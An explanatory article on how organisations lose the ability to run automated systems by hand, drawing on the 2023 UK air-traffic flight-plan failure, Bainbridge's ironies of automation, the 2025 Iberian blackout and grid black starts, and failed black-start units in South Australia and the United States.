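# Losing the ability to run systems by hand after automation

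## What a manual fallback consists of

A manual fallback is the set of people, procedures, equipment and information that lets a system run, perhaps more slowly, without its usual automation. Examples include pilots who can fly with the autopilot off and a hospital's stock of paper charts. Fallbacks cost money and sit idle nearly all the time, so they tend to shrink once a machine does the work. Often nobody decides to shrink them, and managers learn how much is left when the automation stops.

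28 August 2023 was such a day for British air traffic control. A computer system at the Swanwick control centre in southern England takes in the flight plans that airlines file, works out which part of each route crosses UK airspace, and passes the details to controllers. That day it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris whose route involved two waypoints with the code DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software matched the wrong one and computed an exit from UK airspace that came before the entry. It then disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so that no corrupt data would reach controllers. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and failed in the same way, and both were down within about 20 seconds.

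After that, staff typed flight plans in by hand. They could enter about 60 an hour, compared with as many as 800 in a normal busy hour, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). NATS, the company that runs the service, restricted flights until just after six in the evening. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, but the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people, many of them for days, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

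### The five parts

The fallback worked, but at less than a tenth of normal capacity. A manual fallback has five parts, which help explain why capacity was so low: people with current skills, usable procedures, equipment that accepts manual control, information that remains available after the failure, and enough staff for the workload.

Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry. The other control centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, also had terminals, but its staff used them only for very minor edits. NATS had never trained them to enter a full flight plan, so they could not help enter the plans by hand.

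Flight data was a tighter limit. The controllers' own system holds processed data for the next four hours, but once the automatic feed stops, that data goes out of date as aircraft change speed, height and route. Controllers cannot work safely from outdated data, so staff mostly typed in updates for flights already in the air, which left little capacity for flights waiting to depart. NATS told the review panel that storing more data would not have helped much, because after about two hours the changes come in faster than the existing staff can type them.

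A thin manual fallback can be reasonable if someone has deliberately chosen it. According to the review, NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra typists, working around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, to reach 80% of what the machine does. They would cost £10.75 million a year and make more typing errors. The panel agreed that this was not worth it. Given the cost of the August failure, the extra staff would pay for themselves only if a failure of that size happened at least once every seven to nine years, even assuming they would have prevented all of the loss.

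Information can also go missing in other ways. In October 2021, a faulty network change took Facebook's services offline and disrupted many of the internal tools its engineers needed to find the problem (Facebook, 2021). In November 2026, Vermont officials took the state's police dispatch and records software offline after word of a security threat, and some officers went back to pen and paper. Brattleboro's police chief said that response times had not suffered, but that officers were arriving with less background on the people and the situation, which can make a call more dangerous (Solsaa, 2026, *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage*).

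The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a very similar list, written for a narrower purpose. Some nuclear plants rely on workers to operate equipment by hand, outside the control room, if a fire damages the normal controls. Reviewers using the commission's 2007 guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, check that the equipment will work and that workers can reach it, that instruments will still show what needs doing, that procedures and training cover each action, and that there are enough people without counting the fire brigade. They also check that workers can finish the actions in time to prevent damage, and they expect crews to rehearse periodically, physically carrying out the actions as far as possible.

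The guide's most useful distinction is between feasible and reliable actions. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so dependably under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible. Without such trials, standby equipment or skills can have a dormant failure, a fault that stays hidden until an emergency exposes it.

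A shortage in any of the five parts slows the work, as in Vermont, and the complete absence of one stops it. A surplus in another part does not compensate. At Prestwick, for example, seventy terminals would have loaded no more flight plans than the ones already there.

### Running a system by hand and restarting it

Typing in flight plans by hand kept some aircraft moving, but restoring the automatic system required different people with different knowledge. The troublesome flight plan was still at the front of a message queue, so every time engineers reconnected the system, the queue sent the plan again and the system shut down. NATS's engineers knew the queue software and the flight-plan software well, but they knew much less about the link between them and lacked clear documentation of it. The on-call specialist took an hour and a half to reach the site. More than four hours passed before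 anyone called the manufacturer, whose engineers reckon they worked out within 30 minutes that the plan should be moved into a different queue.

Restoration knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to bring a stopped system back into service, is easy to overlook because nobody needs it while the system runs well. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an October 2025 outage that began with an empty address record for a database service. Customers' virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, but new ones failed to launch. Engineers repaired the record in a little over two and a half hours. The software that manages the physical machines then had to re-register a very large number of them at once, and registrations expired before it could finish. Engineers had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this, so they worked one out as they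 went, slowing the incoming work and restarting selected machines. Launches were not fully back to normal until more than eleven hours after the repair.

Facebook faced a similar hazard in 2021. Electricity use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems. Its engineers had rehearsed for large outages in "storm" drills, and they brought the load back gradually without further trouble, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*. The drills don't fully explain why Facebook's restart went better, because the two faults were different, but the other company had to invent part of its restart procedure in the middle of the night. Power grids are the hardest to restart, because most power stations need outside electricity to start. Restarting a grid from the few that don't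 is called a black start.

### What people know and cannot write down

Even good documents may not solve most of this, because some of what people know is tacit knowledge, which is know-how they use but have not written down and may be unable to put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gave this standard argument in *Tacit Knowing*. Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they keep it upright, or explain it wrongly, yet they ride perfectly well.

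Polanyi's point applies to more than physical skills. People recognize a familiar face at a glance, yet any description they give of it would fit millions of others. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside. Such skills can be taught, but only because pupils discover by trying what the teacher could not explain. A written procedure leaves out the same kind of knowledge, and a reader with no experience of the work may be unable to supply it.

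Tacit knowledge can sometimes be written down, at least in part. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and that this can help in training. He thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the separate movements must still find the knack of combining them. People and procedures are therefore poor substitutes for each other in a manual fallback. Written instructions lose a good deal of their value when the last person who has done the job leaves.

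### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of what automation does to the people left in charge. It is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

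Operators gradually lose both physical skill and knowledge of the process when they stop running it by hand. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skill, especially timing, fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may now control the plant like a novice. They also have trouble interpreting the plant's response, since a wobble might come from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge of the process also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Finally, an operator who must take over suddenly has had no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to do this.

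A take-over usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it calls for unusual actions, and the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Automation produces the opposite, which is the irony that gives the paper its title. Better automation fails less often, so operators get less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

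She also reported a worry that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, skills that later operators would never have the chance to learn.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument based on a modest set of laboratory and industrial studies. It gives no figure for how fast any skill fades, though researchers have since measured this for pilots and others. Her argument also depends on failures being rare. She noted that where alarms go off all day, operators stay in practice without any special effort. The British flight-plan failure only partly fits her account. Swanwick staff typed in rejected plans as part of their normal work, so they were in practice, but there were too few of them. The engineers fit her account better, because they faced a fault that had not occurred in over 15 million flight plans.

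She proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, giving them simulator practice. She acknowledged that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of. More recently, people who use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work with tools and little human direction, have taken an interest in her argument. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software practitioner's essay, applies the argument to office work that agents do while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong.

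### Three kinds of loss

Bainbridge's operators are still at their desks and their controls still work, but they are out of practice. Skill decay is the fall in a person's performance after a period without practice. It looks like the easiest loss of a fallback to reverse, as long as there is something to practise on and time to do it.

Organizations also lose tacit knowledge when people retire, change jobs or are let go. An organization can therefore lose the ability to do something even though no individual has forgotten how. To get it back, it has to find the people who left or have newcomers work it out again.

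Even skilled operators need equipment, and it can disappear when somebody removes the hand controls, sells the old machine or lets a software licence lapse, often for the sensible reason that keeping two systems costs more than keeping one. Vermont was fairly lucky in that officials are considering a return, as a stopgap, to the system that the failed software had replaced. Even so, Solsaa reports that they hope to have a temporary system by the end of the year and to train staff on it in January, well over a month after the shutdown.

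These losses make one another more likely. Nobody can practise after the old equipment is gone, and without practice there is little reason to hire people who could run the system by hand.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person or workforce once had, because a machine now does the work. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, traces the worry to the factories of the late nineteenth century. Never-skilling means that newcomers never learn the skill, because a machine did the work from the start. The term has spread through recent writing on AI in medical training, and Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), reviewing the medical literature, examine a closely related effect that they call "upskilling inhibition". The difference between deskilling and never-skilling matters for recovery, because a never-skilled surgeon or pilot has no old skill to refresh and has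 to learn from the beginning, from a teacher who may have retired. For medicine, at least, a 2026 news feature from JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, found few data on either effect and reports that often seem to conflict.

### Work that never had a manual form

All of this assumes that people once did the work, which is not true of some automated tasks. The Amazon database service at the centre of the 2025 outage keeps hundreds of thousands of address records up to date in each region as machines come and go, and people never did this by hand. Other tasks are too fast for people. For a reactor fault that develops within seconds, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and not building the plant if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

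For this kind of work, the alternatives are to stop safely or switch to a second automatic system. A second system helps only if it is an independent backup, meaning that it shares no critical part with the first. NATS's two flight-plan computers had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software, so a single flight plan disabled both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

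If a system once had a manual form, losing it need not be permanent. Given enough time, people can retrain staff, rewrite a procedure or rebuild a machine. The time needed depends on what has been lost, and the people who rely on the system can wait only so long, perhaps two hours for flight data and perhaps some weeks for police records. The cases that follow consider when the manual form can be restored within that time.

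## Restarting the grid after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. Engineers took about 12 hours to restore all of Portugal's transmission grid (the high-voltage network that carries power from large plants to towns) and just under 16 hours to restore Spain's. Several of the plants that should have restarted the Spanish grid failed, and much of the recovery began with electricity from France and Morocco.

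### Why a power station needs electricity to start

A large power station has to run oil pumps, cooling pumps, fans, fuel-handling equipment and control computers before it can generate electricity. These draw power from the grid while the station's own generators are off, so the station cannot start if the whole grid is down.

Before November 1965, planners paid little attention to black starts, in which power stations restart without electricity from the grid. That month, a blackout cut off 30 million customers in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, some of them for 13 hours, and many utilities found that they had no way to power up their own stations. *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources* (Gracia, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US Department of Energy, traces black-start planning to that failure.

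Hydroelectric plants are the best suited to black start, which means starting up without power from the grid. Their water is already stored behind the dam, they need little power to start, and many have a small diesel generator that runs the spillway gates and can also start the plant. Gas turbines also start quickly, but they need a pressurized gas pipeline, and keeping up the pressure takes electricity. Coal boilers take many hours to heat. Nuclear plants usually need several days to restart, and they have to reserve their backup generators for shutting the reactor down safely. Hydro makes up about 10% of American generating capacity but about 40% of the units that utilities maintain and test for black start.

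### A black start, step by step

After a blackout, operators may not know which circuit breakers are open, what is damaged or how far the outage extends. They begin by telephoning power plants and neighbouring control rooms to find out, and they put the switches into known positions. If they skip these steps, they may connect their only working generator to a damaged line or a whole city.

Meanwhile, the crew at a black-start plant starts the diesel generator, uses it to power the plant's pumps and controls, and brings a turbine up to speed. They add a second unit as soon as they can, because if a lone generator trips, everything it was supplying loses power. The plant and the lines it feeds form an island, a small live section of grid disconnected from the rest.

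Next, operators energize a line to a larger plant that cannot start by itself. Engineers choose this route years ahead, preferring one with few switches and transformers. The main danger is high voltage. A Spanish government committee that investigated the blackout explained that lines carrying little power produce reactive power, and that a surplus of it raises the voltage. Reactive power is the part of alternating current that sustains electric and magnetic fields. In a restart, every line carries almost no power at first. Operators can have the generator absorb the surplus, connect some customers early, or switch in a shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power. If the voltage still climbs too far, protective equipment disconnects the line or the generator, and the operators have to begin again.

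Operators reconnect customers in blocks, and the size of each block matters because supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. A shortfall in supply slows the generators and lowers the frequency, which is normally 50 hertz in Europe. Suppose one 100 MW hydro generator supports an island, and its spinning parts store enough energy to supply its full output for three seconds, which is fairly typical. If operators connect 10 MW more than the turbine is producing, the frequency starts to fall by about 0.8 hertz per second. Unless the turbine responds, the frequency reaches 48 hertz in about two and a half seconds. In normal operation, that is the last of the six levels at which Spain's grid automatically disconnects customers. On a 30,000 MW grid with the same proportion of stored energy, the same 10 MW shortfall would lower the frequency by only about 0.003 hertz per second,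 too little for anyone to notice.

Demand is also hard to predict after an outage. Electric motors draw about ten times their normal power as they start, and refrigerators and pumps that usually run at different times all start together. Operators therefore have to judge how large a block of demand the island can take, how long to wait before adding the next one, and which users to reconnect first. Gas compressors and the grid's own communications have high priority because the restart depends on them. Hospitals, water works and the power supply to nuclear plants also have high priority.

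Solar panels can make these calculations wrong. An operator who connects a neighbourhood on a sunny afternoon expects demand, but after a few minutes the rooftop panels there may switch back on and supply power instead. The frequency then rises, and the hydro plant has to cut its output, perhaps by more than it can. Grid operators cannot see or control most small panels, so they may not know why the island is becoming unstable.

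In a large blackout, crews build several islands at once, because working outward from a single plant could take days. Before closing the breaker between two islands, operators adjust them until their voltages and frequencies match and their waves rise and fall together. A poor match can trip or damage generators. Operators also need to agree which plant will control the frequency of the combined island, or the two control rooms may counteract each other's adjustments.

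The last step is to reconnect to neighbouring grids, which then hold the frequency steady. If a neighbour never lost power, operators can reconnect to it first and import electricity. Engineers call this top-down restoration. Spain used it along with bottom-up restoration, which starts from a region's own black-start units.

### The collapse and the restart

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a 49-member expert panel to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) found no single cause. Voltage in Spain rose quickly, and the means of controlling it were too weak or too slow. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have. As voltage rose, generators disconnected to protect themselves,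 which raised it further for those still connected. It was the first European blackout of this kind. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects the popular explanations that Spain had too much renewable energy or too little inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines.

Hernani, in the Basque Country, was the first substation on the peninsula to regain power, which came from France at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, according to Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). Morocco began supplying the south at 13:04. Three minutes later, operators connected the first Spanish customers, 31 MW of demand at the border town of Irun. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) puts Spain's total loss at 25,638 MW, so this was about 0.1% of the lost demand.

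Restoration was slow over the next few hours, according to the Spanish government committee's chronology. A second French connection reached Catalonia at 13:35. The link to Morocco tripped, and at around 14:34 operators had to start the southern island over. All the nuclear plants had outside power for their own equipment by 14:46. The first large fuel-burning unit did not join the grid until 15:14, more than two and a half hours after the collapse.

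The restoration plan divided Spain into seven zones and relied on hydro plants that could start unaided. By 15:30, eight black-start islands were running. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's final report, lists failed bottom-up attempts in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante (the Mediterranean coast around Valencia), Toledo and Andalusia. Operators had to bring power into those regions from neighbouring ones. The failures seem to have affected every zone except the two with links to France, Aragon-Catalonia and Duero-France.

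Although attempts failed in Galicia and Asturias-Cantabria, the government committee counted both regions among the places where hydro plants had created islands. Some of these islands may have formed and then collapsed, or crews may have succeeded on a later try.

Between 17:49 and 19:53, operators joined the main islands together. At 18:36 they sent power that had originally come from France over a line into Portugal, where crews had been building their own islands. The Portuguese grid was then running at the common European frequency again. More cross-border lines returned to service during the evening, although a faulty breaker kept one out for about five hours. The whole Portuguese transmission grid had power again at 00:22, and the Spanish one at about 04:00.

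Many customers waited longer than those times suggest. After the transmission lines were live, local companies still had to reconnect their own networks, and there had to be enough generation for each new block of demand. Only about half of Spain's demand had been restored by late evening. The figure reached 99.95% at 07:00 the next morning.

### What slowed the recovery

Spanish rules require certain plants to provide black start, the ability to start without power from the grid. According to the government committee, several of them could not do this stably and joined only after receiving power from another part of the grid that was already running. This delayed the network of live lines that operators needed to supply everyone else. The public version of the committee's report omits the plants' names and the reasons they failed. The problem, which lay dormant until the blackout, could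 have been worn equipment, unsuitable settings or crews with too little practice.

Many of the hydro plants' first attempts to restart failed, but the border connections made up for much of this. All three main electrical islands had outside support, from France in Catalonia and the Basque Country and from Morocco in the south. The 16-hour recovery is therefore a poor guide to how quickly Spain could restart alone. If the collapse had spread into France, Spain would have depended far more on its own hydro plants. An island nation without links to its neighbours would always have to rely on its own plants.

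Communications failed as well. Power Magazine reports that Red Eléctrica and its Portuguese counterpart kept their own voice systems, but distribution companies, which run the local networks, and some power plants lost theirs. This was a common-cause failure, since the blackout also disabled some of the telephones people needed to restore power. A black start depends heavily on conversation because a control room cannot safely reconnect a block of customers without knowing how much load the plant supplying them can take.

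Several distributors also could not operate some of their substations remotely, even after power had returned and they had permission to connect more customers. They sent crews to switch the equipment by hand, and the control rooms had trouble contacting them on the way. The work was slower in thinly populated areas, where a crew has to visit more substations, farther apart, to restore the same amount of demand. This is the clearest example from that day of a manual fallback working. It worked because the substations still had manual controls on site and the companies still had people who knew how to use them. A distributor without those controls or crews would have had to repair its remote system before it could reconnect the customers those substations served.

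Solar power may also have made the restart harder. The collapse came at midday in spring, and the panel found that generation outside the operators' control made it harder to keep islands stable. The hydro plants may therefore have performed worse than they would have at night. A restart plan written for a grid with little solar power can also go out of date as more solar is added.

### Tests, drills and telephones

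The panel recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years. The tests should also check that the plant can support an island, with the generator in different operating modes and real demand, such as pumps or batteries, connected. Digital Substation adds that a plant should repeat the test after any significant change to its voltage regulator or protection systems.

Realistic testing matters because European rules from 2017 already required companies to test restoration equipment periodically and to review restoration plans at least every five years, yet the Spanish failures still happened. A plant can pass a test by starting its turbine and still be unable to hold a small island steady as customers reconnect, which is harder. Black-start units have failed in other countries too, some soon after passing tests.

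The panel proposed that transmission operators, distributors and large grid users hold joint exercises at least every three years. They would practise deciding who controls the frequency, reconnecting customers in blocks and joining islands, the parts of the grid that have been restarted separately. Each company can rehearse its own part alone, but the panel was concerned about mistakes that happen when control rooms at two companies have different ideas about who is in charge. Three years is still a long gap for skills that hardly anyone uses between exercises, and staff turnover could easily leave a shift with nobody who attended the last one.

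The panel also wanted grid operators and important power plants to have at least 24 hours of voice and data communications that do not rely on the public telephone network. That would have covered the 2025 restoration with some margin, but it might not be enough for a country without neighbours able to help, or for a grid with serious physical damage. The panel asked for clear rules on when solar panels may reconnect during a restart.

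All of these recommendations are voluntary. Spain has taken some steps of its own, which its energy regulator, the CNMC, described in *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026). A royal decree ordered a special inspection of the restoration capabilities of every company involved in a restart. New rules, still in draft in March 2026, would define which plants must provide black start, require periodic tests and provide payment for the service. Payment seems sensible, because plant owners otherwise bear the cost of maintaining equipment and training staff for a blackout that may never happen. The regulator also noted that the new rules would not solve the problem of remote controls and communications in a long outage, and that the network companies would have to examine their own installations.

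### Where manual control was too slow

The blackout happened partly because people were doing a job by hand that a machine should have been doing, so this case doesn't show that grids need more manual control in general.

Spain's operators switched shunt reactors manually. In the half hour before the collapse, voltage dipped during power swings on the grid, so operators disconnected some reactors to raise it. When voltage then rose sharply, they needed those reactors to bring it down. At 12:32 only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E. Operators had to decide which other reactors to connect and then switch them in, and they didn't have time. The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and the last link to France tripped 27 seconds later. ENTSO-E's panel recommended that grid operators control shunt reactors automatically.

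*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, reports that operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage during the morning. Within one ten-minute period they switched out 17 reactors, brought five lines into service and changed the voltage settings of a direct-current link twice. Software that checks whether a grid is secure typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so operators who act that fast can move the grid into a dangerous state before the next results appear. EPRI concluded that manual switching is an ineffective way to manage such fast changes. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish electricity companies that own power plants, paid for the review and have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's conduct. But the independent panel reached much the same view about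 the reactors.

A grid operator can automate the reactors and still keep people able to restart the grid, because the two jobs have little in common. Voltage control requires a known response to a measurable quantity within a few seconds. Restoration takes hours, and staff have to deal with damaged equipment and missing information, telephone other companies and choose which customers should wait. None of those decisions has to be made within 27 seconds. Software can help with a restart, but the control room still needs people who can carry on when a plant fails to start or a substation does not respond.

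Operators who switch reactors all day learn how voltage responds. They will lose that practice when a machine takes over, but they may need it during a black start. A reactor is generally either fully on or fully off, so a correction that is small for a national grid can be large enough to upset an island, and automatic settings meant for normal operation may be wrong for a restart. An operator would have to recognize this and take control. By Bainbridge's argument, this makes training more important after the automation is installed, and its cost belongs in the budget for the new equipment.

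Europe is not especially well prepared to provide that training. EPRI points out that Europe has no common standard for training and certifying grid operators, whereas North American operators are regularly evaluated against a shared one. Some European transmission companies train operators only on the job, which is reasonable for daily work but cannot teach a black start, since most operators will never see one. Others use simulators, but many cannot reproduce the fast voltage changes that brought down the Spanish grid.

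## Black-start plants that failed in South Australia, Texas and the eastern United States

The public report on Spain's blackout does not explain why several black-start plants failed. There is a fuller account for South Australia, where plants failed during a real black start after the state lost its whole grid in 2016. American regulators have also counted the designated black-start units that broke down or ran short of fuel in two winter storms, in 2021 and 2022. The American grids stayed up, so those figures show how many units had these problems when a collapse was most likely.

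### South Australia, September 2016

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three high-voltage lines in South Australia. Several wind farms cut their output after repeated voltage dips, and the main link to neighbouring Victoria tripped under the extra load. About 850,000 customers lost power at 4:18 pm eastern time. Two power stations, Quarantine and Mintaro, had contracts to restart the grid, and both had passed tests earlier that year. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), by the national market operator, AEMO, explains why neither provided this service.

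At Quarantine, a small generator was supposed to start a larger one, unit 5, which would then power the pumps and controls of the big Torrens Island power station. The small generator started normally, but a circuit breaker tripped when the transmission company, ElectraNet, connected it to unit 5. Three attempts to close the breaker used up the energy stored in its mechanism, so a crew had to go to the site to reset it.

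The problem had not appeared in tests because they used a different switching order. In tests, ElectraNet closed the breakers between the two generators before starting the small one, so the voltage on unit 5's transformers rose gradually. In its emergency procedure, the small generator reached full voltage before the breakers closed. This sent a surge of current into the transformers, and unit 5's control system tripped the breaker. The two procedures protected a customer's equipment in different ways, and the method used in tests was impossible in a real restart. AEMO had copies of both, but neither its testing staff nor those of Origin Energy, which ran the plant, knew that the procedures differed.

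Origin offered to use several small generators together instead. AEMO decided against it because nobody had tried this before and the risks were unknown.

Mintaro's main generator needed power from an emergency diesel generator to start. The diesel started automatically when the grid failed, but broke down after five seconds with badly damaged windings. Lightning struck very close to the plant at about that time and probably caused the damage.

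Power from Victoria restarted South Australia's grid. The lines on the Victorian side were still live, and AEMO and ElectraNet had planned from the start to use them alongside Quarantine. By 6:28 pm operators had connected the Victorian supply to Torrens Island, and the first customers had power by 7 pm. By midnight operators had restored 80–90% of the demand that the damaged network could still serve. AEMO estimates that Torrens Island could have begun restarting about an hour earlier if Quarantine had worked. Mintaro's failure caused no delay, because that plant could not have started Torrens Island alone.

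Losing both contracted plants delayed South Australia's restart by only an hour because Victoria still had power. In *The Black System Event Compliance Report*, the Australian Energy Regulator found that Origin had met its obligations, even though its plant did not work. The regulator thought ElectraNet could have consulted Origin and AEMO about the switching procedure, but found no breach there either.

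### Two winter storms in the United States

In February 2021, extreme cold disabled much of the generation in Texas, and the grid operator, ERCOT, cut off customers for nearly three days. At the peak, it cut 20,000 MW of demand, according to *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation by FERC, the federal energy regulator. The cuts prevented a total collapse, although the grid reportedly came within minutes of one.

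Texas had 28 black-start units at the time. De Chant (2021) reported in *Texas’ “failsafe” generators failed, risking weeks-long catastrophe* that nine of the 13 primary units and six of the 15 backups had outages during the storm. Some could not get enough fuel, and the cold damaged others. Utility Dive reports that Mark Henry, chief engineer of Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the state, later told regulators that about 82% of the units had failed, which would be 23 of the 28. The later figure seems to include units that failed to start or ran at reduced output, as well as full outages.

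Texans were paying for these units to be ready. The Austin American-Statesman's *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid* describes a gas unit near Houston that shut down just as the grid came closest to failing, although its owner was due more than $1.5 million over two years for black-start service. Such payments may be too low, since American owners can spend more on preparing and fuelling black-start units than they receive for them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Texas Is Pressed to Do More To Prepare for Power Collapse*.

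In December 2022, another storm hit the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the United States east of the Rockies. Outages affected 155 designated black-start units with a combined capacity of about 19,000 MW, and 119 of them ran on gas, according to *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), a study by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids. Henry's *Blackstart Capability Study* counts 248 separate outages in four days. Operators cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand, the most in that grid's history, and the grid also stayed up.

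These numbers don't show what share of plants would have failed in a black start. The Texas units were not necessarily all out at once, since a unit that lost its gas one morning may have been running again by evening. The count of 155 eastern units doesn't give a failure rate without the total number of units the region had designated. But the storms never required any plant to start without power from the grid, so some of the units that ran well could still have failed in a black start.

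### Hidden faults and how often to test

Black-start equipment is especially prone to dormant failures, and real emergencies seldom reveal them. *Black system events*, a fact sheet from the AEMC, which makes Australia's electricity rules, lists only three such events in the country, in 1964, 2009 and 2016. Owners therefore have to rely on tests to find these failures, and a standard formula shows roughly how much the interval between tests matters.

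Suppose that hidden faults occur at random at a rate of λ per year, and that a test every T years finds every fault, which the owner then repairs. Just after a test, the chance that the unit has a hidden fault is zero. After t years it has risen to 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the chance that the unit will be out of order when a blackout comes at a random time:

average unavailability = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

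If λT is small, the answer is close to λT/2. A fault is about equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

For example, a unit that develops one hidden fault every ten years on average (λ = 0.1) is unavailable about 14% of the time if its owner tests it every three years, the minimum frequency that the European panel recommended. Annual tests reduce this to about 5%.

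Grid operators reduce the risk further by having several units. If three units each fail 14% of the time, independently, all three will be out of order together only about 0.25% of the time. But black-start plants often share a gas pipeline or are exposed to the same cold front. Suppose a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a frozen gas supply. That cause alone disables all three about 1.4% of the time, and coincidental failures bring the total to about 1.5%, six times the figure for independent units. A fourth unit on the same pipeline would barely help, because the shared cause would still disable all four about 1.4% of the time.

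| Chance of being out of order | Tests every three years | Tests every year |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 14% | 5% |
| All three units, independent faults | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| All three units, a tenth of failures shared | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Annual testing makes a set of three units more than twenty times safer if they fail independently, but only about three times safer if they can fail from a shared cause. With common-cause failures, an operator can add backups and test them diligently, but most of the remaining risk usually comes from what the backups have in common.

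Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that tests find every fault. ElectraNet could have run its usual test at Quarantine every week without finding the problem, which appeared only with the emergency switching order. The formula also assumes that faults are unrelated to the emergency, but the storm that brought down South Australia's grid probably destroyed Mintaro's diesel generator too.

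Port Lincoln, a coastal town in the same state, had three local generators that all passed test runs the day before the storm. At the rate used above, the chance of a hidden fault one day after a test is about 0.03%. The generators restored the town's supply at 7:15 pm, but two failed before 1 am because of the severe weather. The third could not hold a steady frequency, so operators took it offline, and the town lost power again.

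A shared gas supply can fail in the same way. A successful test in October is weak evidence that gas will reach the plant in a February freeze. Owners also may not know how much cold their plants can withstand. Utility Dive reports that federal staff reviewed the December 2022 storm and found that nearly 80% of the outages from freezing happened at temperatures above the units' documented minimum.

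### From "sufficient" to nine recommendations

Power Magazine's *Sufficient Blackstart Capability Exists on Grid, Say NERC, FERC* describes the two regulators' joint review of nine American utilities, published in May 2018. Some of the utilities had fewer black-start units than a decade earlier, but all nine had verified that they had enough for their restoration plans. The review warned about units that relied on one fuel and had neither storage nor a guaranteed supply, and less than three years later, units in Texas were short of fuel.

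The 2018 finding that the utilities had enough units for their plans may have been correct, but it assumed the units would work. ERCOT made a similar assumption more recently. The simulations it used to confirm that it had enough black-start plants assume an uninterrupted supply of gas, according to FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023). That assumption is optimistic, because cold weather had just interrupted the state's gas supply. Even without cold weather, a blackout could interrupt the supply by stopping electric pipeline compressors.

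NERC's 2025 study covered the rest of the country. Its staff and the regional reliability bodies, working with FERC, surveyed all 11 reliability coordinators, which oversee restoration across wide areas of the eastern and western grids. They also questioned selected transmission companies and owners of gas-fired black-start plants, and asked three gas organizations to take part. They reused questions from the Texas study so the results could be compared. The answers were confidential, which probably encouraged candour, but the study is mainly a record of what companies reported about themselves.

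A binding NERC standard, EOP-005-3, requires each transmission operator to have a restoration plan, approved by a reliability coordinator, that names its black-start units and the lines they will energize first. FERC and NERC concluded that the standard does not fully account for how much the electricity and gas systems depend on each other. A separate cold-weather standard does not specifically address a blackout that cuts power to the heaters that keep a plant's pipes from freezing. Restoration plans also had no clear criteria for how long a black-start unit can sit idle in freezing weather before it needs extra protection.

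Of the 79 organizations that answered a question about gas contracts, 42% lacked firm ones for supply, pipeline transport or both, so other customers could come first in a shortage. About half the black-start units could burn a second fuel, often oil. Only three of the 11 coordinators set a minimum stock of backup fuel. They required enough for 12 to 16 hours, which would leave little or no margin in a restart as long as Spain's. Texas decided to require 72 hours of fuel at full output from 2024, although ERCOT can exempt a plant if too few qualify.

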